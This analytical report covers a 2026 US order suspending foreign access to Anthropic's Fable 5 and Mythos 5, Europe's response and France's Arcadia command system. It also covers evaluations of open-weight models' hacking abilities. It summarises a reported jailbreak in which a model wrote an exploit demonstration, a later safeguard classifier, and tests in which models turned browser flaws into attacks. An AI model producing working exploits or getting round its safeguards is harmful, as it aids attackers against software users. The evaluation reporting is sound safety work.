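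The two models were three days old and shared the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organizations that look for and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic calls this arrangement Project Glasswing.

### The order and its reversal

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Under US export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees. For example, a Dutch engineer on a temporary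 visa could not keep working on Fable without a license, though one with a green card could.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to cut off Americans too. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the safeguards (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the company had 90 minutes to respond and no earlier warning of a security threat (Nachez, *The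 United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow. The user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers, and that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave eight other models the same task, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration.

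Anthropic was defending its own product, but some evidence supports its account. The company reports that testers at the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. According to the New York Times, some officials involved later regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading. The government had a better argument about the model in general, because only the safeguards prevent the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell openly.

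Access returned in steps. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for named organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide. Mythos 5 went first to a set of American organizations, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

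In exchange for the reversal, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

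### How an export control can reach a model on a server

Export law developed around things that cross a border, such as a machine, a blueprint or a file. It also covers "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own laboratory, the law treats that as sending the technology to France.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China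 and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

Whether the law reaches a hosted model depends on what counts as the export. When an analyst in Lyon asks Fable a question, the text travels to a data center, the model computes a reply, and the reply travels back. The weights stay where they are. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might try to control:

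- The weights are the easiest to control, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so this would affect only foreign employees who handle them.
- Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, a cyberattack tool. This would not cover an answer about French grammar.
- Access to the running model is what Lutnick's letter covered, and it is the hardest to justify. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

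The government could answer that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, with great effort, but the deemed-export rule still excludes the compiled version. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot controlled technology if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make a program controlled technology.

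An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the requirement a week later, which removed much of the reason for a ruling. The requirement's legal weakness did not protect European users in the meantime, because Anthropic had complied the evening it was imposed.

### The withdrawn chip rule of 2025

A year and a half earlier, in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had published a very different control on AI exports, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for advanced chips. Ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were in the top tier with Britain and Norway and could import chips almost freely. The other seventeen, including Poland and the Baltic states, were in the middle tier, with national caps on chip imports. The rule also put the weights of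 the most powerful closed models on the export control list. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it, saying it had "stifled American innovation".

Poland took the tiers as an insult, but its officials could read them in advance, argue about them and plan around them. The caps applied only to future purchases, so a data center in Warsaw would have kept the chips it had. The June order came without notice and ended a service already in use. It made no distinction between allies and rivals, so a French hospital needed the same license as a Chinese laboratory. It also left France and Poland in the same position, whereas the chip rule would have given them different interests.

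### What stopped working

Few organizations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, and European Business Magazine's *The AI War Has Already Begun* reports that their pilot projects halted overnight. Most of them could go back to Opus 4.8, switch to a model from OpenAI or Google, or run an open-weight model. Users whose software automatically moved to the newest model probably had the most to repair. Greenberg Traurig told its clients to look for this setup.

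None of the European military systems described so far is known to have used either model. The French ministry's chatbot runs on the ministry's own machines, and the image recognition in a strike drone runs on board. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, linked the shutdown to drones and counter-drone defenses as well as cybersecurity. He was right about cybersecurity, but the shutdown would not have affected a drone guided by a small model on its own chip.

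The cutoff hurt cyber defense the most. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in a power company's software, for example, before attackers find them. Older models can do some of this work, but the flaws that only Mythos would have found stay open, and attackers may still find them. The German internet industry association eco warned of consequences for European cybersecurity in *Anthropic Embargo* (2026). In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), the legal scholar Christakis pointed out that the order restricted access by nationality rather than by threat, so it denied the model to a French defender of critical infrastructure but was not directed at a cybercriminal with an American passport.

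It is less clear which European institutions lost a tool they were using. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the order cut off both NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But ENISA had only been offered access. When heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported the offer, the conditions and timing were still undecided, and ENISA's meeting with Anthropic came after the order. The NATO claim also looks uncertain, because the same article describes ENISA as the first planned user outside the United States and Britain.

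### Reactions in Brussels and Paris

The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). He also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Commission then opened talks with Washington about access.

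On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published a short note, *Dependence Day?* (2026). It said the suspension had made the kill switch real and listed earlier cases: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The Council read the June order mainly as part of the American contest with China, an attempt to keep Chinese developers from distilling the new models.

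The Council's most useful point was that hosting American services in data centers on French soil might help in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off, because the company would still answer to Washington. It also proposed a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing, more effort to hire the foreign engineers whom the order had locked out of their own employers' models, and reserving a share of Europe's public supercomputers for frontier research. The proposals covered the whole economy and included little about the armed forces.

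French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 summit at Evian that week, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended as a guest. Newsday (2026) reported that on 17 June Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the dangers of frontier models but criticized their response as "strictly nationalist". He asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they could switch off access like a light. According to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), his preferred solution was to give allied "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

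The Europeans who complained loudest about dependence were also asking for the American models back. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a hospital network that needs a flaw repaired in June cannot wait for a European model that might arrive in 2029.

### Military risk or a quarrel with one company

Mathilde Velliet of the French Institute for International Relations said the ban "materialises a risk that had been on everyone's mind". For a defense planner, the way the ban was imposed is as worrying as its result. One department acted on a disputed report without consulting allies, and a service went offline worldwide the same evening. If an American official can do that to a commercial chatbot in peacetime, a planner has to assume it could also happen during a war, when Washington and the planner's own government might disagree about much more.

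Christakis accepts that the dependence is real but denies that Washington meant to use a kill switch against Europe. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included. No American law gave it a clear and immediate power to recall an AI model from domestic users, so it turned to export control, which can restrict foreigners' access but not Americans'. In the 1990s, the United States similarly restricted the export of strong encryption but not its domestic use. On this view, the rule singled out foreigners because of the legal tool used, so it is weak evidence of the administration's motive.

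His argument fits the first two weeks better than the last few days. On 26 June, Washington began restoring access to Mythos 5, starting with American organizations that operate critical infrastructure and their foreign employees. European grid operators remained cut off, although they faced the same attackers.

There is also evidence that the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The think tank CEPA noted that both the United States and Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. If that dispute explains the order, a European ministry could conclude that it should avoid Anthropic and otherwise continue as before.

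OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick eased the Mythos restriction, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI was acting on a request, not an order, but a customer in Warsaw still had no access. For a few days, even a ministry that had taken the precaution of signing up with two American suppliers could not have used the newest model from either.

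The order therefore demonstrated a narrower military risk than many European politicians claimed. A cyber command that relies on the newest hosted American model can lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to Europe. It can still use the previous model, so the risk is greater when the newest model is much better than the previous one. The order provided no evidence about the risk to weapons or to models that armed forces already hold on their own servers.

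### Which defense plans changed

The French government made the most announcements after the order, but most of what it announced had started earlier.

| Plan | Before 12 June | After 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| France's domestic intelligence service replaces Palantir | ChapsVision won the first part of the tender in 2024 | Government names ChapsVision as the replacement on 16 June |
| France's defense AI gets special legal status | Ministry has its AI agency, the Asgard supercomputer and the Mistral agreement | Minister announces the status on 19 June |
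| France funds AI generally | Earlier national AI plans | Government announces €655 million through 2030 on 16 June |
| EU supports chips, cloud and AI | Commission presents its package on 3 June | Commission cites the order as a further reason |
| Germany builds an alternative to Palantir | Military has a shortlist by April | Selection continues |

The intelligence service's change of supplier has the clearest link to the order. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced it four days after the cut-off, saying that France should not depend on partners who could turn off "the tap on access" to AI (Molle, 2026, *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu*). Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* describes the American order as the stated trigger.

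The order does not seem to have changed the choice of supplier. ChapsVision had been in the tender since 2024, and governments take longer than four days to choose a supplier for their intelligence data. Nor does the order seem to have changed when Palantir's software will be removed. Palantir replied that its contract remained fully in force, and the government had not yet set a timetable for the change. The order may have brought the announcement forward, and it certainly strengthened Lecornu's speech.

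It is harder to tell whether the order led France to give defense AI a new legal status. On 19 June the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defense AI an "essential security interest". The phrase matches Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state set aside ordinary EU rules, including those on open tendering, to protect such interests in the arms trade. If Vautrin uses it that way, the ministry could give more contracts directly to French companies. In its communiqué, *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the ministry justified the step by citing the rapid change of the battlefield and the need to be ready for a major war by 2030. The timing suggests that the order helped, since Vautrin spoke one week after it, on a visit devoted to AI sovereignty. But the visit also marked progress on the robot unit Pendragon, which was already well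 under way.

A minister told the Assemblée nationale that France must depend only on itself in fields such as defense. France had been saying this since at least 2024, when it created its defense AI agency. Most of the €655 million was for civilian uses, such as chatbots for public servants and for the state health insurer.

Germany had also started earlier. In February, the two universities of the German armed forces completed a study of AI sovereignty in defense, *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), at the defense ministry's request. In April, the head of the cyber command turned down Palantir. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (2026), a Bundestag motion by the opposition Greens, cited the order but dealt mainly with the economy.

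No European defense ministry has publicly said that it started, canceled or redesigned a military program solely because of the June order. But ministries rarely publish their plans for losing a supplier, and the units with the most reason to write such plans, those that defend military networks, are among the most secretive.

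## Summer and autumn 2026: France's Arcadia and the dispute over who controls it

On 8 June 2026, four days before Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, France began testing in Poland whether Arcadia, its AI command system, could exchange data with its allies' systems. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, had told reporters that Arcadia "is our response to Maven", the Palantir software that NATO's headquarters use (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). He asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or look for something else. By September, officials in Berlin were asking a similar question about Arcadia.

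### Several programs under one name

Like Maven, Arcadia is meant to combine battlefield data into one picture and help officers choose targets and plan. French generals describe it as a combination of programs rather than a single product. One of them is a "kill web", which General Olivier Coquet, head of the army's technical section, presented at the Eurosatory arms fair (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness*). In the older kill chain, a drone's report passes through fixed steps to one particular gun battery. In a web, as in Ukraine's DELTA system, any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon within range, so losing one battery or headquarters does not stop the strike. The French army will start with Atlas, Thales's artillery system, and extend the web from there.

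Arcadia also builds on Artemis, the ministry's older data platform. A French defense-innovation official cautiously told The Wald Brief that "we have some layers", referring to generative AI, tactical mapping and data fusion.

Justel named Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus among the companies involved and said the army was also developing uses of its own. France has not published who builds what, but the companies' other products suggest how the work is divided. Mistral makes language models. Safran.AI, formerly Preligens, sells the Odin software, which detects and identifies objects in camera feeds, and Thales makes SwarmMaster for controlling groups of drones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*. Airbus builds reconnaissance satellites and military communications equipment. The army has also developed a language model for staff officers, Berthier, named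 after Napoleon's chief of staff.

### A network of command posts

French officials say the main technical difference between Arcadia and Maven is the layout. Rommen's *NATO drills* describes Arcadia as a mesh that links command posts to servers in the field, and Maven as more centralized. In a mesh, each post keeps its own copy of the data it needs and sends updates to the others by whatever route is open. A post that loses contact can keep working from its copy and catch up later.

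Suppose that enemy jamming leaves each radio link working 80 percent of the time. If two command posts can exchange data only through a central server, both of their links to it have to work:

0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent

In a mesh with a third post, they can use either a direct link or a detour through the third post. The exchange fails only if both routes fail:

1 − (0.2 × 0.36) ≈ 93 percent

Real jamming covers whole areas, so neighboring links tend to fail together and the gain is smaller.

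The layout also has drawbacks. Two posts that lose contact with each other may each assign a gun to the same launcher, and the software has to reconcile their records afterward. A server in a vehicle runs smaller models than a data center does. Each additional server needs updates, and the enemy might capture it along with its data.

The contrast with Maven may be due as much to the users as to the design. NATO initially bought Maven for large headquarters far from the front, where a central server is easier to protect. Colonel Bruno de San Nicola, a French officer at NATO, wrote in December 2025 that Maven and Artemis were complementary, because Maven works now and Artemis represents the autonomy Europe will need later.

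### Three trials without published scores

The army first tried Arcadia in Dacian Fall, an exercise in Romania, and then in Orion 26, a large exercise in France. The third trial was at NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), from 8 to 26 June 2026.

CWIX tests whether systems can work together. In a typical test, one country's system might send the position of an enemy vehicle, and the testers check whether another country's system shows it in the right place, with the right security label, and passes it on unchanged. More than 4,000 people from over 40 countries ran more than 30,000 tests on more than 600 capabilities, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). Participants can fail, fix the fault and try again, so a failed test there would not be a scandal.

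NATO's account does not name Arcadia or give results for any national system. The French generals have said where they tested Arcadia but have not published how many of its messages other systems read correctly, how fast it passed on a target, how often it misidentified one or how the mesh coped when links failed. General Benoît Desmeulles, who commands the French 1st Army Corps, came closest in April, when he told Ruitenberg that his corps was seeing "very, very good" results from putting data at the center of its work, with "still a little way to go". He was describing a way of working and gave no figures. An army has good reasons to hide its software's weaknesses from Russia, but a country choosing between Arcadia and Maven would need to see the test results privately.

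The public argument over NATO standards is also hard to settle. Justel said Arcadia is built to comply with Federated Mission Networking, the rules that let allies join their national networks for an operation, and that Maven had not integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven complies with the principles of those rules and that it was working with NATO toward official certification. In early June, Maven therefore lacked full certification, and France's statement about Arcadia concerned its design rather than any certification.

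Justel, who was promoting the French system, said that several countries were interested in it and that European partners had told him they chose Maven because they had no alternative. Expressing interest does not commit a government to adopting the system. Palantir said it would welcome the chance to connect Maven to Arcadia.

### What Macron and Merz signed

On 17 July 2026, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz met at Nörvenich in western Germany. According to both TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* and Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *法德聯手打造軍用 AI 系統，正面挑戰 Palantir* (2026), the two countries had agreed only to study replacing Palantir's military software. However, TNW presented the news as a promise to replace it, and the TechNews headline says the countries are joining forces to build a military AI system.

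The Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) adopted a text that is much weaker than the headlines. France and Germany "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone" and consider what each country offers in data security, AI and cloud computing. The text gives Arcadia as an example, "as well as comparable German solutions", whereas TNW called Arcadia the starting point. The paragraph on the backbone mentions neither Palantir nor Maven, and it sets no budget, deadline or lead organization.

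The two governments chose the weak verb deliberately, as the wording of the other paragraphs shows. They "will define" a common standard for fighters and drones in air combat, and they "will continue the implementation" of JEWEL, a joint early-warning project. For command software, they promised only an examination. They also set up a regular dialogue between the German state secretary for armament and the head of the DGA, France's arms procurement agency, where officials can carry out the examination.

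### Berlin's objection

On 3 September, Politico reported on internal German government notes about Arcadia. TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* summarized Politico's report without having seen the notes. German officials feared replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones. They observed that Arcadia's data and technology came exclusively from French defense companies and named Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. Working with Arcadia, they wrote, "must not undermine national efforts" to build Germany's own platform. But they accepted that Germany would have to share information with the French system so that the two systems could work together later.

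The list of suppliers is weaker evidence than it looks. Airbus is a European group in which the French and German states hold roughly equal stakes, and its defense division is based near Munich. The list may also change, because the French armed forces had not yet awarded the main contracts. *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (Fauroux, 2026) reports that Thales was campaigning for them in October against ChapsVision and the Danish company Systematic, and that the armed forces wanted to open up the program. If Systematic won a large part, Arcadia would no longer be all French.

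The French state would still direct Arcadia, so that part of the German worry is reasonable. A French government is much less likely than an American one to cut off Germany, because France and Germany share EU law, a mutual-defense treaty and a border. But European partners do block each other. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and for years it held up a British sale of Eurofighter jets there because the jets contain German parts. In a crisis, France would be more likely to refuse to share source code with a German user, or to put the French army first in an upgrade, than to cut off access.

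EU procurement rules would not help Germany here. The design-authority test for SAFE loans bars only restrictions imposed from outside the program, so Arcadia could pass it with entirely French software that German engineers are not allowed to change, which would leave Germany without sovereign control of the system.

Germany also has its own shortlist of suppliers for a national platform, and a joint system would take business from them. Helsing, Germany's largest defense AI company, has offered to supply the German brigade in Lithuania with an early version of its new targeting software, Clarity, within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. If the brigade starts using Clarity in 2027, a rival to Arcadia will already be in place in the unit Germany considers most urgent.

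### Money and timetable

The EU left Arcadia off its list of defense projects of common interest, which can receive grants, and accounts of why differ. The Commission's published assessment cited unclear aims or immature plans. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that the Commission found Arcadia too French for now, while the projects it selected involved around ten manufacturers from several countries. Both explanations may be true, since a project that combines several national programs under one name is hard to describe to outsiders and hard for them to join.

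According to the German notes, France lost a €3.3 million grant that it had tried to keep. Fauroux calls Arcadia a multi-billion-euro program, so the grant would have covered less than 0.2 percent of it. France lost more politically, since a label from Brussels would have helped persuade other countries that Arcadia was a common project. If France now pays for nearly everything, it will expect to make the decisions, which makes the system harder to share. The Commission said France could apply again when the project is more mature.

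French officials have given several dates for Arcadia:

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | General Desmeulles | a first system within months, ready for exercises in September 2027 |
| October 2026 | press report after a presentation on 29 September | in service at the end of 2027 at the earliest |
| November 2026 | Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the DGA | some contracts by the end of 2026, a version that forces can use by mid-2027 |

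Lahousse's forecast comes from InternetUA and the October date from Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*. The two dates are consistent if forces receive a working version in mid-2027, use it in the September exercises and put it into regular service afterward. That leaves about six months between the first contracts and a usable version, which is plausible only if the companies can build on the prototype that the army took to Romania and Poland. Relying on that prototype favors the companies that built it and makes it harder to open the program to others.

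The Netherlands wants a full alternative to Palantir by spring 2028. Even if Arcadia enters service on time, the Dutch would have only a few months to test it, connect their databases and train staff. A six-month delay would push it past their deadline. The German platform might not be ready for them either, since Germany expects to use it fully in 2028.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, used the gap to accuse European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology, according to Oren (2026) in *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*. Karp sells that technology, but his accusation has some force for the months before Arcadia or a German system works. Boursorama's *IA de défense : Arcadia, l'écosystème numérique que la France veut faire émerger* (2026) quotes the French chief of the defense staff, who answered a similar argument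 in October by saying that France could not rely on China or the United States to master its data. He was making a case about the coming decades, while Karp was concerned with the next war.

### Contract clauses that force systems open

The DGA is reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers toward open systems, and the review will shape Arcadia too. The agency's head, Patrick Pailloux, is behind the review, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026).

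An architecture is open in this sense if another company can replace one part without the original supplier's help. Suppose the first version of Arcadia uses a Safran.AI model to find vehicles in drone video, and a start-up later develops one that works better in snow. If the Safran.AI model is built into the rest of the code, the main contractor has to take the software apart to replace it, at a price and on a schedule that the contractor sets. If the contract requires a documented interface, the start-up can build its model to take in an image with a time and position and return a box, a label, a score and a record of the source, as the interface specifies. The army can then compare the two models on the same video before it switches.

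A contract that only requires an "open architecture" could still let the supplier publish an interface that leaves out half of the functions, or charge for every connection. An effective clause would give the state the right to pass the interface description to competitors. It would also require the supplier to update that description after every software release and to prove, before final payment, that another company's part works with the system. The DGA was still reviewing its clauses in November.

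Suppliers can object that companies may invest less in a system if they have to admit rivals to it, and that when a strike goes wrong, each supplier can blame another's part. The army would need its own engineers to find the fault, and France is better placed than most countries to employ them because it has AMIAD.

The clauses would bind companies that sell to France, but would not by themselves give Germany any right to change Arcadia. If the French state owned the interface descriptions, though, it could give them to Germany without asking Thales or Mistral, which would remove one obstacle.

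### National control and common use

A country has the most control over a system it can change without asking anyone, but its allies have the most reason to adopt the system if they must be asked about every change. France and Germany cannot fully have both sole control and this incentive for allies, but they can choose which parts to share.

Open interfaces take the least engineering work. If six command systems (say Arcadia, a German platform, Maven, Britain's planned system, DELTA and SitaWare) each needed a separate translator for every other, engineers would have to write and maintain fifteen. With one common standard, they would need only six adapters, one per system. General Philippe de Montenon, who commands French land forces and operations, said Arcadia's purpose was to let allied systems communicate, and that France had to solve this problem in the very short term. But an interface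 can only transfer information that both systems can represent. If the French software records a confidence level for each target and the German software does not, that information is lost in the transfer.

Shared ownership of the code would address Berlin's objection more directly. Each government could hold the full source code of the common core, with the right to inspect it, alter its own copy and keep using it if the partnership ended. Secret functions could stay in national modules outside the core. Decisions would be slower, however, and the two countries' copies would diverge as each altered its own, unless somebody paid to keep them compatible. Companies would also resist, since Mistral earns money from models it does not give away.

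National data stores would address the German cyber chief's objection to Palantir, which was about outsiders' access to the national database. Each country would keep its records on its own servers and answer allies' requests according to its own rules. For example, a French officer could ask whether Germany had seen a launcher in a certain wood and receive a position and a label, but not the intercept they came from. The French software would have to rely on the label, and would still need the report's source to avoid counting one sighting twice.

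France and Germany have already accepted versions of all three ideas for other equipment in the July declaration. For aircraft, they chose "an open and modular architecture" with shared interfaces, after their joint fighter project collapsed earlier in the year following long disputes between Dassault and Airbus. They also plan to hold equal rights as shareholders in KNDS, the Franco-German tank maker, and to link their satellites in "federated space systems" that protect national sovereignty. The fighter project's collapse is a reason to start with the interfaces and data stores, which each country can build at home, and leave a common code base for later.

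The Franco-German Brigade would be a hard test of this approach. Under the declaration, it will take part in exercises with the NATO corps headquarters at Szczecin in Poland. Its French and German officers work in one command post, so connecting two national systems through an interface would leave colleagues at neighboring desks using different systems. They may also have to exchange data with a NATO headquarters that uses Maven. The brigade needs one program that both armies may alter, but nothing the two governments signed in July provides for one.

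## Up to December 2026: has the European effort spread dangerous capabilities?

European defense AI could put dangerous capabilities into more hands in several ways. A program that two armies may both copy and alter can leak from either of them. Developers can publish a model's weights, thieves can steal them, and rivals can train on the model's answers. Engineers can take what they know to a new employer, and an enemy or a customer can take apart a weapon that contains AI. Each of these does harm only if outsiders gain something that Chinese or American models did not already offer.

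Publishing weights matters most, because a developer can't take them back. Mistral published the weights of Large 4, its trillion-parameter model, on 29 October 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained it over about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centers. Mistral planned roughly three weeks of testing with developers, security experts and government authorities before releasing the weights. No public evidence shows that defense money paid for Large 4, but the French armed forces are a customer, so their spending helps support the company.

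### How far open models trail closed ones

Most recent measurements put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The figure also depends on the date of measurement, because the lag grows each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and Raschka found a lag of 93 days on 3 December, a month later.

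*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months when the questions are private, but by four to six months when they are public. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates the scores. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be an example. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. But according to the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the center had written and kept private.

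Hacking is the dangerous ability that governments have measured best. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on their cyber index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

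It is unclear whether open models will catch up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long, but that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Epoch found that the gap in general ability has widened a little, which is a good reason not to count on this.

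### What a given ability costs

Price limits criminals as much as ability does, and prices are falling quickly. AISI compared what models cost on hacking tasks that they solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model of similar skill released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The drop varies a great deal between models, as GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than the closed model it matched.

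Large 4 does little to lower the price. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that a task on the October preview cost over four times as much as on comparably capable open models. The final version costs $2.06 per task, about half the preview's $4.21, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

### What open models can do for an attacker

British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, then the strongest open model, on a simulated 32-step break-in that the best closed models complete in six or seven of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 reached 11. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on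 its own once someone gets it inside. Their simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately built attack path, so a real one would be harder.

They also asked the models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most damaging attacks let an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 never produced one of these, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

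A later test used real updates to a different browser, Firefox. Its developers publish repairs in the open code before the update reaches users, and a skilled reader can work backward from a repair to the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that need only one click from the victim. Each cost roughly $1,000, which an ordinary criminal gang could afford.

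Large 4 is much weaker at this kind of work. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models on 100 private practice websites and services without showing them the source code. By 25 November, Claude Opus 5 had broken 22 of them, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21, Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 and Large 4 three. Large 4 does better when it can read the code and has to find, reproduce and repair flaws. Mistral reports that it scored 51 percent on such a test, but Mistral's own chart shows two Chinese open models at 56 and 57 percent.

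The evidence on biology and chemistry is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The testers did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show whether a novice could make anything with them. In May 2025 the American security company Enkrypt AI reported that two older Mistral models had suggested ways to make the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures. Neither test covered Large 4.

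### How long safeguards last

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure applies to the model as Mistral released it, and anyone with the weights can modify the model.

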